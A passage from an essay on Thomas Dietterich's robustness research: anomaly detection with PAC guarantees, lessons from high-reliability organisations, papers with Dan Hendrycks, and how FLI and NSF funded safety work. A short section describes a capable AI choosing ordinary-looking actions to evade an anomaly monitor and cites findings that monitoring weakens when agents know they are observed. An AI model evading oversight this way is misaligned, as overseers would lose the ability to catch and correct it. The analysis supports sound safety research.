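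Dietterich gives two reasons why engineers cannot build a complete model. First, nobody can list every condition that must hold for a car to start, such as the absence of a potato in the tail pipe. Second, a more complex model needs more training data to reach the same accuracy, so a complete model would need an enormous amount.

According to Dietterich, a high-stakes system has to withstand mistakes by its operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and gaps in that model. His example of a misspecified goal is again the self-driving car that takes an order to hurry to the airport literally, and he calls this "a particularly serious form of human error". He then sets aside goals, operators and cyberattacks, and says the gaps interest him most because they would remain even if engineers solved everything else. This is also true of goals, since a car with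 a perfect model of the road could still run people over on its way to the airport. Dietterich chose the gaps out of interest and offers no evidence that goals matter less.

Most of the address surveys eight ideas for making AI robust. The four that deal with known unknowns all involve planning against an imaginary opponent who may tamper with the model within fixed limits. A planner can, for instance, maximise the average of its worst 10 per cent of outcomes instead of its overall average. In Dietterich's illustration, this raises the bad-case average from 3.06 to 3.94 but sacrifices many of the best outcomes. Chow and colleagues proved in 2015 that this plan is also the best defence against an opponent who can multiply the model's probabilities by a combined factor of up to ten along any course of events. Such an opponent can make a skid ten times as likely, but cannot introduce an event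 that the model leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

Dietterich had four other suggestions for those events: detect that the model has failed, learn causes instead of correlations, run several different methods side by side, and give the system more knowledge. His FLI project concentrated on detection.

### Why a classifier takes a new object for an old one

Dietterich had come across the problem of unfamiliar inputs while studying insects. Scientists judge the health of a stream partly by the insects in it, and identifying them by hand is slow. His group trained a vision system on images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and it did well on test images from the same groups. But a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species. Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for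 each group, so the system labels every picture of a leaf as an insect.

The classifier's confidence is an unreliable warning that an image is unfamiliar. A neural network computes a score for each of its categories and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the differences between the scores affect the result. With two categories, scores of 10 and 2 give the first category a probability of 99.97 per cent, and so do scores of 2 and −6. The lower pair may mean that the image resembles neither category, but the conversion discards this information. When Dietterich's group tried rejecting images on which the insect classifier had low confidence, the threshold that made the two error rates equal wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the known insects and accepted 20 per cent of the new objects.

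*AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), a page on FLI's website, contains an early progress report from the project. The team tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels with a stated probability of including the right one, and can return an empty set when no label fits. On familiar categories, its accuracy matched the stated probability. The team then showed new categories to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The more training data the forest had, the more confident it became that the new objects belonged to old categories. A neural network trained on ten categories of photographs made similar mistakes with sprites from the computer game NetHack.

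The trees probably agree more often because extra examples clarify the boundaries between the known categories. The examples contain no information about objects outside those categories, so strong agreement shows which known category fits best but not whether any of them fits.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Dietterich's remedy was to put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores each object by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. In an early test, the letters A and B were the known categories and the rest of the alphabet was new. Catching more than 95 per cent of the new letters meant raising false alarms on half of the As and Bs. In practice, setting the threshold is even harder because engineers have no labelled examples of new objects and so cannot directly count how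 many the detector misses.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found an indirect way to count them. The five authors include Dietterich and Hendrycks. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes a guarantee that holds with high probability and within a small error. The method needs a clean set of known objects and a second, unlabelled set that mixes known and new ones, such as images collected by cars on ordinary roads. It also needs *a*, the share of new objects in the mixture. For any threshold, let *F* be the fraction of a group that scores at or below it and so raises no alarm. The mixture is made up of known and new objects, so

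F_mix = (1 − a) × F_known + a × F_new

and therefore

F_new = (F_mix − (1 − a) × F_known) / a.

An engineer can measure F_known on the clean set and F_mix on the mixture. The formula then gives F_new, the fraction of new objects that the detector misses, even though none of them are labelled.

Suppose the mixture contains 10,000 objects and *a* is 0.05, so 500 are new and 9,500 are known. At some threshold, F_known is 0.96 and F_mix is 0.9125. Then 9,125 objects raise no alarm, and 9,120 of these should be known objects (96 per cent of 9,500). The other 5 are new, so the detector misses 1 per cent of the 500 new objects. In the paper's terms, the detection rate is 99 per cent and the false positive rate, the share of known objects that raise an alarm, is 4 per cent. Even so, 380 of the 875 alarms are false, because known objects are so much more common.

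The algorithm sets the highest threshold that keeps its estimate of F_new within the target, since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. If the engineer doesn't know *a* exactly, it is safer to guess too high. With a guess of 0.06 in the example, the algorithm calculates that 9,400 objects are known and that 9,024 of them should raise no alarm. It counts the other 101 silent objects as new, which gives an estimated miss rate of 17 per cent of the 600 objects it treats as new. It then lowers the threshold until the estimate meets the target. The true miss rate falls below 1 per cent, but more known objects raise false alarms.

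A guess of 0.04 has the opposite effect. The algorithm calculates that there should be 9,216 silent known objects, which is more than all the silent objects it found, so its estimate of missed new objects is negative. It would then raise the threshold and miss more new objects. The proof that overestimates are safe also requires that, at every threshold, known objects are at least as likely as the mixture to score below it. A detector that fails this condition is of little use.

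The method needs a great deal of data, because dividing by *a* magnifies sampling errors. If chance made F_mix 0.9175 instead of 0.9125 in the example, the estimated miss rate would jump from 1 to 11 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds if each of the two sets contains more than

n = ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − a)/a)²

objects, where ε is the permitted error in the miss rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For *a* = 0.05, an error of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, *n* is about 33 million. Halving the share of new objects roughly quadruples it.

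### What the tests found

In experiments, the method worked with far less data than the theorem requires, but it caught a smaller share of new objects when they were rare. In simulations where the target was to catch 98 per cent of new objects, it caught 71 per cent when each set held 100 objects and only 1 per cent of the mixture was new. With 10,000 objects in each set, it caught 93 per cent. When 10 per cent of the mixture was new, it caught 97.5 per cent, though its false positive rate was 8.8 per cent, against 3.7 per cent for a perfectly chosen threshold.

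On six public data sets, with a target of 95 per cent, false positive rates ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent. The method came very close to the target on three of the six and on two further sets of images. When the researchers overestimated *a* by up to one percentage point, detection improved by 1 to 5 percentage points, but the false positive rate rose by 1 to 33.6 points. Overestimating *a* means the system misses fewer new objects, but the extra false positives can also be dangerous. For example, a car that slowed down for an extra third of the ordinary things it saw would endanger the traffic behind it.

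In an interview on FLI's page, Dietterich said the team could guarantee "with high probability" that it would find 99 per cent of new objects. The guarantee holds only if the new objects a system later meets come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample. That assumption is reasonable for an insect survey, where next year's unfamiliar species will probably resemble this year's. It fails for kinds of object that did not exist when the cars collected their images. Liu and colleagues add that it also fails when an adversary chooses the objects, and that this kind of guarantee then makes no sense. The method therefore covers unlabelled objects that already appear in the collected data, but not unknown unknowns in general.

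An alarm also has to lead to a safe action. Dietterich suggested that a car might slow down and pull over, and that in general "removing energy from the system is a good idea". But he recognised that braking may cause an accident if the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, so the right response depends on the road and the other cars.

### Reliable organisations

Many alarms go to a person, and Dietterich next asked whether that person could handle them. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), a short essay, starts from a dispute over whether people can run dangerous technology without disasters. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts responded by studying aircraft carriers,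 power grids and nuclear plants that seemed to avoid such accidents.

They called these "high-reliability organisations" and found five habits in them. These organisations treat a long run without failures as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations and hire people who will disagree. A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practise responding to surprises so that they get better at improvising. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

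Dietterich wanted teams of people and machines to have the same habits. An AI system should monitor its own behaviour, the people and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should also model its own expertise and its operators', so that it can pass each problem to the right person. This is the "competence modeling" he had described to GiveWell in 2014, extended from the machine to the team.

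He also argued that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. In 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, the South Wales police found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich calls the share of alarms that were false, 91.3 per cent, the false alarm rate. The false positive rate in the 2018 paper is a different measure, which here would be the share of innocent passers-by whom the system flagged. A police force can cope with this many false alarms by having staff check each match. Dietterich objected to face recognition in body cameras because an officer confronting someone who may be armed cannot do that. The same detector can therefore be acceptable in one organisation and dangerous in another, which is more useful for a regulator to know than an accuracy figure alone.

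His last recommendation is more doubtful. He proposed that AI systems monitor the human team for complacency, hubris and similar faults, and said that a system that detects them "should be empowered to halt operations". In the Edge essay he had warned against giving autonomy to systems that people do not understand, and the power to overrule an entire crew gives a system considerable autonomy. Stopping is often the safe choice, but not for an air traffic control centre with planes in the air. His proposal also doesn't cover what happens if the AI system itself has poor judgement.

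Dietterich's essay warns of "catastrophic" errors and "devastating consequences". The danger he describes comes from powerful technology that magnifies human failings and design errors, as a machine gun magnifies the harm an angry man can do. He does not mention machines that escape control. His approach has since been applied to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on the same studies of high-risk organisations.

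### The papers with Dan Hendrycks

The 2018 paper has five authors, with Hendrycks listed last. In July of that year, he and Dietterich released the first version of a benchmark for image classifiers, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018). They replaced it the next year with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Both versions list only the two of them as authors, and the later one acknowledges a grant from FLI.

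The benchmark tests how well classifiers recognise familiar objects in poor conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of distortion, including blur, snow, fog and compression, at five levels of severity to the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Robustness researchers had mostly studied worst-case performance, using adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly to fool a particular classifier. The benchmark instead measures average performance on common distortions.

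Its main result was that the later network ResNet-50 classified images more accurately than AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, but coped no better with damage to them. The error rate on clean images fell from 43.5 per cent for AlexNet to 23.9 per cent for ResNet-50. On damaged images, ResNet-50 made about 77 errors for every 100 of AlexNet's, after an adjustment for difficulty. But when only the errors added by the damage were counted, ResNet-50 made 105 for every 100 of AlexNet's, so its advantage on damaged images came from its lower error rate on clean ones. Some newer and larger networks improved on both measures.

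At the end of 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich returned to unfamiliar objects in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, written with Mazeika (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). They trained classifiers on a second collection of unrelated images and penalised them for favouring any category on those images. The classifiers learned to give low confidence to other kinds of unfamiliar image too. A classifier of house numbers that had also been trained on natural photographs could flag emojis. At a setting that caught 95 per cent of new objects, the false positive rate fell from 34.9 to 9.5 per cent on one standard set of ten categories and from 66.3 to 14.0 per cent on another with 200. On a set of 100 categories it fell only from 62.7 to 38.5 per cent. This paper complements the one by Liu and colleagues, which sets a threshold for whatever scores a detector produces, because better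 scores allow the same guarantee with fewer false alarms.

These joint papers give the usual reasons for reliability research. The benchmark paper refers to "safety-critical applications", and the paper on outliers begins with new diseases, failing sensors and astronomical discoveries. One author went on to lead an organisation concerned with human extinction, but the papers show no sign of that concern.

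Hendrycks later presented the same problems differently, emphasising "long-term and long-tail risks" in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). He and his co-authors list anomaly detection under monitoring and cite Dietterich's essay on organisations to explain why it matters: people who run hazardous systems need warnings, but they start to ignore them after too many false alarms. The co-authors thank Dietterich for feedback, but this doesn't show that he shared their priorities.

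In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use anomaly detection as their running example of research that can reduce existential risk. They suggest that anomaly detection can help reveal misuse or a system that is gaming a faulty objective, and that in future it "could possibly help detect AI *deception*".

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a reason for pushing reliability further than an ordinary engineer would. They count reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time has four. For most products, another nine is eventually not worth its cost. But an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so they argue that each further nine keeps its value, because it makes the catastrophe ten times less likely and, on a simple model, makes the average wait for it ten times longer. The arithmetic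 is sound if the nines belong to whatever prevents the catastrophe, but another nine in an image classifier does not necessarily have the same value.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think research can reduce existential risk indirectly, by making safety features cheaper or improving safety culture, so they do not require researchers to link their work directly to a particular disaster. This is realistic about how accidents happen, but it means almost any reliability research qualifies as work on existential risk, whatever its author thinks about extinction. By that standard, Dietterich's research counts as long-term AI safety work, even if he did not belong to that field.

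The two framings recommend different research, however. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that more capable AI may be more dangerous, so they want safety researchers to improve detection without improving general ability. According to its *AI Safety Research* page, the Center for AI Safety likewise does not pursue work that makes models safer by making them more capable. Dietterich had no such reservation. The last of the eight ideas in his address was to expand what AI systems know about the world, because he thought they failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing". He would see giving a model broad common sense as progress, while Hendrycks and Mazeika would want to know what else the model could then do.

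### Detection since 2018

Dietterich reported in a 2024 conference talk, *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), that existing methods of detecting new objects "perform poorly with deep learning". One of his slides compares detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen new object gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing scores 0.5. The test used a neural network with 80 known and 20 new categories. Isolation Forest, the detector that Liu and colleagues had used for most of their experiments, scored 0.51 when applied to the network's internal features. The 2018 guarantee would still hold with such a detector, but it would be useless, because if the scores contain no information, catching 95 per cent of new objects means flagging about 95 per cent of known ones too.

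The best detector on the slide used the highest category score before its conversion into probabilities, and reached 0.72. This method can detect when all the scores are low, which is information the conversion discards. It achieved between 0.73 and 0.91 in a range of other tests.

Dietterich had also worked out why it succeeds and where it fails. A network learns to detect the features that distinguish its categories, and an unfamiliar object activates fewer of them. The network therefore registers missing familiar features, not strange new ones. An elephant with wings would pass as an ordinary elephant, because the wings do not reduce the evidence for an elephant. A familiar object may raise a false alarm if it is partly hidden.

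He was more hopeful about foundation models, the very large general models behind systems such as ChatGPT. He said that they represent nearly everything people already know and had brought "revolutionary improvements" in the features a detector can use, though what they have learned may be unreliable. His figures come from much smaller image classifiers and predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems fail to detect something new. A broadly trained model is less likely than a classifier with four categories to misidentify a mattress on the road. But the 2018 method needs a clean collection of everything the system has already learned, and it is hard to see how an engineer would assemble one for a model trained on much of the internet.

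### A competent system with the wrong goal

None of this research deals directly with the paperclip machine. An anomaly detector compares inputs with what the system has seen before. A machine could understand its surroundings perfectly and pursue the wrong objective without meeting anything unfamiliar, so nothing would set off the detector. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave a small example in 2021 of a digital assistant that can book flights with a credit card but books one to the wrong city. A detector could miss this mistake because every step of the booking may look normal.

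Dietterich knew that goals could go wrong in this way. In slides for a workshop talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he begins his definition of robust AI with a system that stays safe despite "errors in the problem formulation". In the interview on FLI's page, he said the big risk is "that we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing", and cited HAL as the example. His detection method does not help against that risk, and he did not claim that it did.

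It could still help in some related cases. A system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new circumstances, and a detector that recognises the new circumstances could stop the system before it acts. The technical abstract of the FLI project also proposed that AI systems track as many variables as possible, including ones irrelevant to the task, to notice "unknown side effects" of their actions. An airport car that monitored the people around it might detect that something was wrong even if its instructions mentioned only speed.

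In the 2024 talk, Dietterich described a case in which the safety rule itself is at fault. A car must stay two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, so the car never comes within two metres and records no problem. To recognise the near miss, the car would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich listed such cases as a subject for future research. They are closer to the problem of misspecified goals than his work on unfamiliar objects is, though the car in his example has no incentive to conceal the near miss.

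A more capable system might want to avoid detection. Engineers could run an anomaly detector on its actions instead of its inputs, as Hendrycks and Mazeika hope to do with deception, but the system could choose actions that look ordinary. It would then be the kind of adversary that Liu and colleagues excluded from their guarantee. This is already a problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites research from that year showing that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know they are being observed, and audits that found gaps in monitoring systems already in use.

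## Grants from funders worried about existential risk

According to GiveWell's account of their April 2014 conversation, Dietterich thought research grants would probably draw more academics to safety questions, though judging the proposals might be difficult. He said funding agencies were less interested in safety research than in improving the basic abilities of AI systems. He hoped a foundation would pay for meetings of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists, and suggested AAAI as the organiser. In the long run, he wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's university research, to support the work through both its computer-science and social-science directorates.

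Funders worried about existential risk helped pay for two programmes that each supported a good deal of reliability research. FLI held a grant competition in 2015 with money from Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy, which was then still a project of GiveWell. In 2023 the NSF opened its own programme, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. The records of both programmes show what the funders hoped for and, separately, how the recipients described their own work.

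### The 2015 competition

Musk, who according to Futurism had called AI humankind's "biggest existential threat", gave FLI $10 million in January 2015. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said the open letter had persuaded him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The researchers' signatures therefore helped raise money that some of them, including Dietterich, later received.

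The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained its purpose in the call for proposals, reprinted in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. FLI wrote that creating AI at or above the human level would be the biggest event in human history, but "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". It would give priority to research that kept AI "robust and beneficial even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could study advanced future AI directly, or they could work on "near-term problems" if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term solutions. A researcher with no opinion about superintelligence could therefore apply, as long as the reviewers could see how the work connected to long-term problems.

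FLI also wanted to pay for research that nobody else would support, and told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally not suit the NSF, DARPA or a corporate laboratory. It offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project and up to $2 million for a policy centre, and expected about half the money to go to computer science. Applicants sent a short proposal by 1 March, and those FLI invited to continue sent one of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these longer proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

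According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), one of its programme officers read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later chief executive of Anthropic. They concluded that the $6 million FLI had set aside from Musk's gift would not cover all the promising proposals, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. On 1 July, Future of Life Institute (2015) announced 37 winners from almost 300 proposals: 32 research projects, one policy centre, and four conferences or educational schemes.

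Judging proposals was hard, as Dietterich had said it would be. Some applicants could not tell what research was eligible, and Open Philanthropy heard that others were concerned about who sat on the review panel. FLI advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure to keep budgets small might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and might partly explain why few winners worked on deep learning.

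### What the recipients said they would do

Eight of the 37 grants clearly went to reliability research. The table sets five of them beside three grants from the long-term side.

| Recipient | Tradition | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Dietterich, Oregon State | Reliability | $200,000 | Learn and act safely despite unknown unknowns |
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | Reliability | $200,000 | Reduce the effort of verifying AI in cars, aircraft and robots |
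| Alex Aiken, Stanford | Reliability | $100,813 | Prove that programs for reasoning with probabilities are correct |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Reliability | $250,000 | Make probabilistic reasoning fast, with guaranteed accuracy |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Reliability | $255,160 | Build learning systems that withstand new conditions and detect their own failures |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Long-term | $1,500,000 | Develop policies for AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains |
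| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Long-term | $111,757 | Train AI students to reason well about aligning AI with human values |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Long-term | $49,310 | Study when human-level AI will arrive and what will follow |

The other three reliability grants went to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a former president of AAAI, and to the machine-learning researchers Brian Ziebart and Fuxin Li. Veloso wanted robots to explain their decisions. Ziebart proposed to base predictions on the worst case that still fits past observations, so that a system would be less confident in unfamiliar situations. Li planned to estimate when an image-recognition network was likely to be wrong, so that a robot could avoid a dangerous manoeuvre.

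The five reliability grants in the table add up to about $1 million, two-thirds of what Bostrom's centre alone received. Some grants on the long-term side were much smaller. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her grant would pay for a part-time researcher for about a year.

### Counting mentions of superintelligence

FLI published a lay summary, a technical abstract or both for each grant, so readers can check how many reliability researchers gave the funder's reasons. They can select the projects that are mainly reliability research, read everything FLI published about each one, and count those whose text mentions AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability, people losing the power to correct or stop a system, or human extinction.

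A keyword search would be misleading here, because some phrases that sound like long-term AI safety are used in a different sense. Ermon uses "super-human performance" to describe programs that play chess and solve crosswords. Ziebart uses "human-level intelligence" to mean the intelligence of human beings, which includes knowing when to say "I don't know".

None of the eight projects mentions any of the three. The same is true of all ten if the selection is broadened to include Daniel Weld's project on planning systems that avoid harmful side effects and Benjamin Rubinstein's on software that tests how easily an attacker can fool a learning system. Ramana Kumar's project is the hardest to place. He proposed to write software for formal reasoning, which is a verification tool, but his summary opens with "smarter-than-human" agents that improve themselves. If his project is included, one of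 the eleven mentions any of the three.

The other 27 grants, including Kumar's, look very different. Thirteen mention AI at or above the general human level. Two more, Paul Christiano's on overseeing goal-directed systems and Heather Roff's on autonomous weapons, deal with human control but don't mention such AI.

The result for the reliability projects is informative because FLI had asked applicants to explain in the lay summary why their work mattered, so anyone who had applied out of fear of extinction had an obvious place to say so. But the summary was limited to 200 words, and applicants also had to explain in their confidential first proposals why their projects fitted the call. Some may have written about advanced AI in those proposals. The count therefore shows how these researchers presented their work to the public, not what they privately believed.

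The reliability researchers could have mentioned superhuman AI without looking eccentric, because Bart Selman, co-chair of the sceptical 2009 AAAI panel, did so in his 2015 FLI abstract. He wrote that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within one or two decades, and he proposed using complexity theory to estimate whether and how quickly superhuman AI might follow. Dietterich had relied on the same theory in his Edge essay. FLI was paying a mainstream computer scientist to study the question on which Dietterich most disagreed with people like Bostrom.

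### Abstracts that come close to the long-term problem

Of the eight, Aiken considers the most distant future. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, he writes that the risks of future AI are "extremely hard to characterize", so he starts from what will probably be true of any AI system. It will be complex software that depends on advanced mathematics, and it will often seem to work even when the programmers have made mistakes, which testing may miss because the answers still look plausible. He therefore proposed to write a mathematical proof alongside the program and update it as the program changes.

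This argument applies to both a spam filter and a superintelligence, which may be why it suited FLI. But Aiken's proofs would establish only that a program updates its beliefs according to the laws of probability, which a machine with the goal of turning the Earth into paperclips could also do.

Ermon's grant, described in Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, was meant to help systems such as self-driving cars estimate, for example, how likely a pedestrian is to cross the road. Exact methods of calculating such probabilities are too slow for large problems, and faster ones usually come with no guarantee of accuracy. He wanted a fast method that also supplied a certificate of its accuracy. His slides on the project, which have the same title (Ermon, 2017), list precise models and accurate reasoning as the two requirements for safety and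 reliability. The list does not include giving the system the right goal. Better models and reasoning would make a car with the right goal safer, but they would also make a machine with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

Liang came closer to the problem of goals. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reports three obstacles to safe AI that Liang described. A driving system may pass its tests without learning "the human values underlying the desired outputs". It may also fail in untested conditions, such as a natural disaster, and it usually cannot detect when its assumptions no longer hold. The first obstacle resembles the long-term worry that a machine will learn the wrong objective, but Liang used a car as his example and did not mention machines resisting correction.

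### The funders' reasons for the same projects

Open Philanthropy named a few research directions that it found especially promising, "though with low confidence", and cited the projects of Veloso, Dietterich and Ermon as examples. It supported Veloso's project out of concern that people may lose the ability to follow what happens inside AI systems as those systems grow more capable, and that researchers who concentrate on capability may neglect the problem. Veloso's own case for the work concerned autopilots, medical assistants and mobile service robots. She argued that people need explanations to accept, trust and correct such machines.

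Open Philanthropy and Dietterich differed less over his project. Open Philanthropy wanted a system in an unfamiliar situation either to keep working well or to recognise that it should not proceed, and Dietterich had promised much the same, although only Open Philanthropy classed the problem under global catastrophic risks. When Etopia News (2015) asked him how the grants related to AAAI, he said the society welcomed them because one of its purposes was "to promote the responsible application of AI technology".

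Open Philanthropy did not need recipients to share its reasons. It thought nobody could yet know which research would matter once AI became powerful, so it wanted experts from many backgrounds to try different approaches. It also hoped to build an academic field, and worried that a badly run competition would put talented people off safety research. Paying Dietterich to work on a problem he already cared about served both aims.

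### The National Science Foundation joins in

In February 2023, nearly nine years after Dietterich recommended involving the NSF, the agency invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its partners were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the closely connected foundation Good Ventures. Three divisions of the NSF's computer-science directorate sponsored the programme, but the social-science directorate, which Dietterich had also wanted to involve, did not.

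The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines a safe system as one whose developers have ensured that "undesirable system behaviors do not arise" after deployment. These behaviours include wrong predictions, crashes and "silent failures", such as unjustified confidence about inputs unlike the training data and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last phrase fits Bostrom's paperclip machine and a digital assistant that books the wrong flight equally well.

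The NSF also asked for resilience to "unknown unknowns", the term Dietterich had used in his FLI abstract. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and support the claim with proofs or rigorous tests. The NSF said researchers might sometimes need to inspect a model's internal workings to find behaviour that testing from outside would miss.

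The programme excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary performance, such as accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika had made a similar distinction in 2022 because they feared that more capable AI would be more dangerous. The NSF did not give that reason, and the rule also makes sense for an agency that already funds general research on accuracy. The programme also excluded work on defending systems against attackers, so Rubinstein's FLI project would not have qualified.

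Open Philanthropy placed its $5 million contribution to the programme under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but the NSF's programme description does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of human control. Applicants in 2023 could therefore seek money from a funder concerned about the danger to humanity without reading about that danger in the description, whereas applicants in 2015 had read about it in FLI's call.

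The two programmes also differed in scale. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects, with up to $800,000 for a smaller project and $1.5 million for a larger one. In its first round it gave $10.9 million to 11 projects (National Science Foundation, *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*). A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison would detect data unlike the training data, researchers at Princeton would monitor robots and intervene when necessary, and a group at the University of Virginia would test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations. Others would work on power grids, guarantees for reinforcement learning, and checking the output of text generators. The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory had a part in two of the awards (Mallon 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural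 NSF SLES Grants*).

The same count for the NSF's descriptions of these projects is also zero. Only Harvard's project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, refers to the long term in its title. Its description is about mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. Straying could include a loss of control, but the description does not mention one. The NSF's descriptions are weaker evidence of the researchers' reasons than the FLI abstracts, because they are only a sentence or two long and the NSF published them in a press release.

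The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and by May 2026 the National Science Foundation listed the programme as archived. Some of the research continues. According to a copy of an award record on the commercial site GrantEngine, the partnership supports a project on small self-driving cars that is due to end in July 2027.

### New research or a new label

The grants may have changed what reliability researchers worked on, which would support the claim that the two traditions came to share problems. Or they may have given a new label to work already under way, in which case the two traditions mainly shared a source of money.

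Platzer's grant fits the second reading best. His verification tool KeYmaera already had many real-world uses when MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), more than a year before the grant. In his abstract, reproduced in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Kumar, 2016), Platzer openly proposed extending the existing tool to systems that rely on AI. According to the progress report on the same page, his team spent the first year making proofs faster and releasing the software, and left modeling AI-based systems for the second. That order may have been sensible, but the first year's work would have been equally useful for verifying systems without AI, such as trains.

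The grant seems to have directed an existing line of Dietterich's research towards a harder question. He told FLI that it would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", yet he had described his research on competence modelling to GiveWell more than a year earlier, and his team had already been studying anomaly detection. Kumar reports that in the first year the team rebuilt its collection of test problems, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft of a journal article. But the team also tested how classifiers respond to new categories, and went on to develop the detection guarantee of 2018.

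Weld had also worked on a related problem before his grant. In the same 2014 conversation, Dietterich had mentioned research by Weld and Oren Etzioni on the difficulty of making a machine obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because it is hard to decide whether an action will contribute to someone's injury. A year later Weld won an FLI grant to help planning systems recognise harm.

Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would. The amounts also make a large change of direction unlikely, since $200,000 over three years is about $67,000 a year.

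Even where the work was not new, the researchers did little of the relabelling. Six of the eight abstracts use the words "safe" or "safety" in the ordinary engineering sense. If the researchers had been relabelling old projects to please the Future of Life Institute (FLI), they would probably have mentioned advanced AI, since the call gave it priority. FLI supplied the new label in its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), which described the applicants as seeking money "to be part of the new field of AI safety research".

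A grant can also influence people in ways that don't appear in the abstract, which is written beforehand. Ziebart's abstract did not mention superintelligence, but in 2016 he organised a workshop on ethics and AI that included it among its themes.

The recipients' papers would help show whether the grants changed their work or only relabelled it. A researcher could list everything the eight published between 2010 and 2020 and sort it by problem, without looking at who funded it. If the grants changed the work, unfamiliar inputs, failure detection and the verification of learning systems should make up a larger share of the list after 2015. Otherwise, only the acknowledgements should change. A shift in topics would still not prove that FLI caused it, because deep learning was spreading quickly in those years and drew attention to the same failures.

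Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would deal with that difficulty. The FLI panel ranked the full proposals, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff were of similar quality. If only the winners then moved towards safety problems, the money was probably the reason. FLI also required each full proposal to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's current research and to list the applicant's other funding. However, the rejected proposals remain confidential, so only FLI or someone with its permission could make the comparison.

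## Workshops that brought the two groups together, 2015 to 2019

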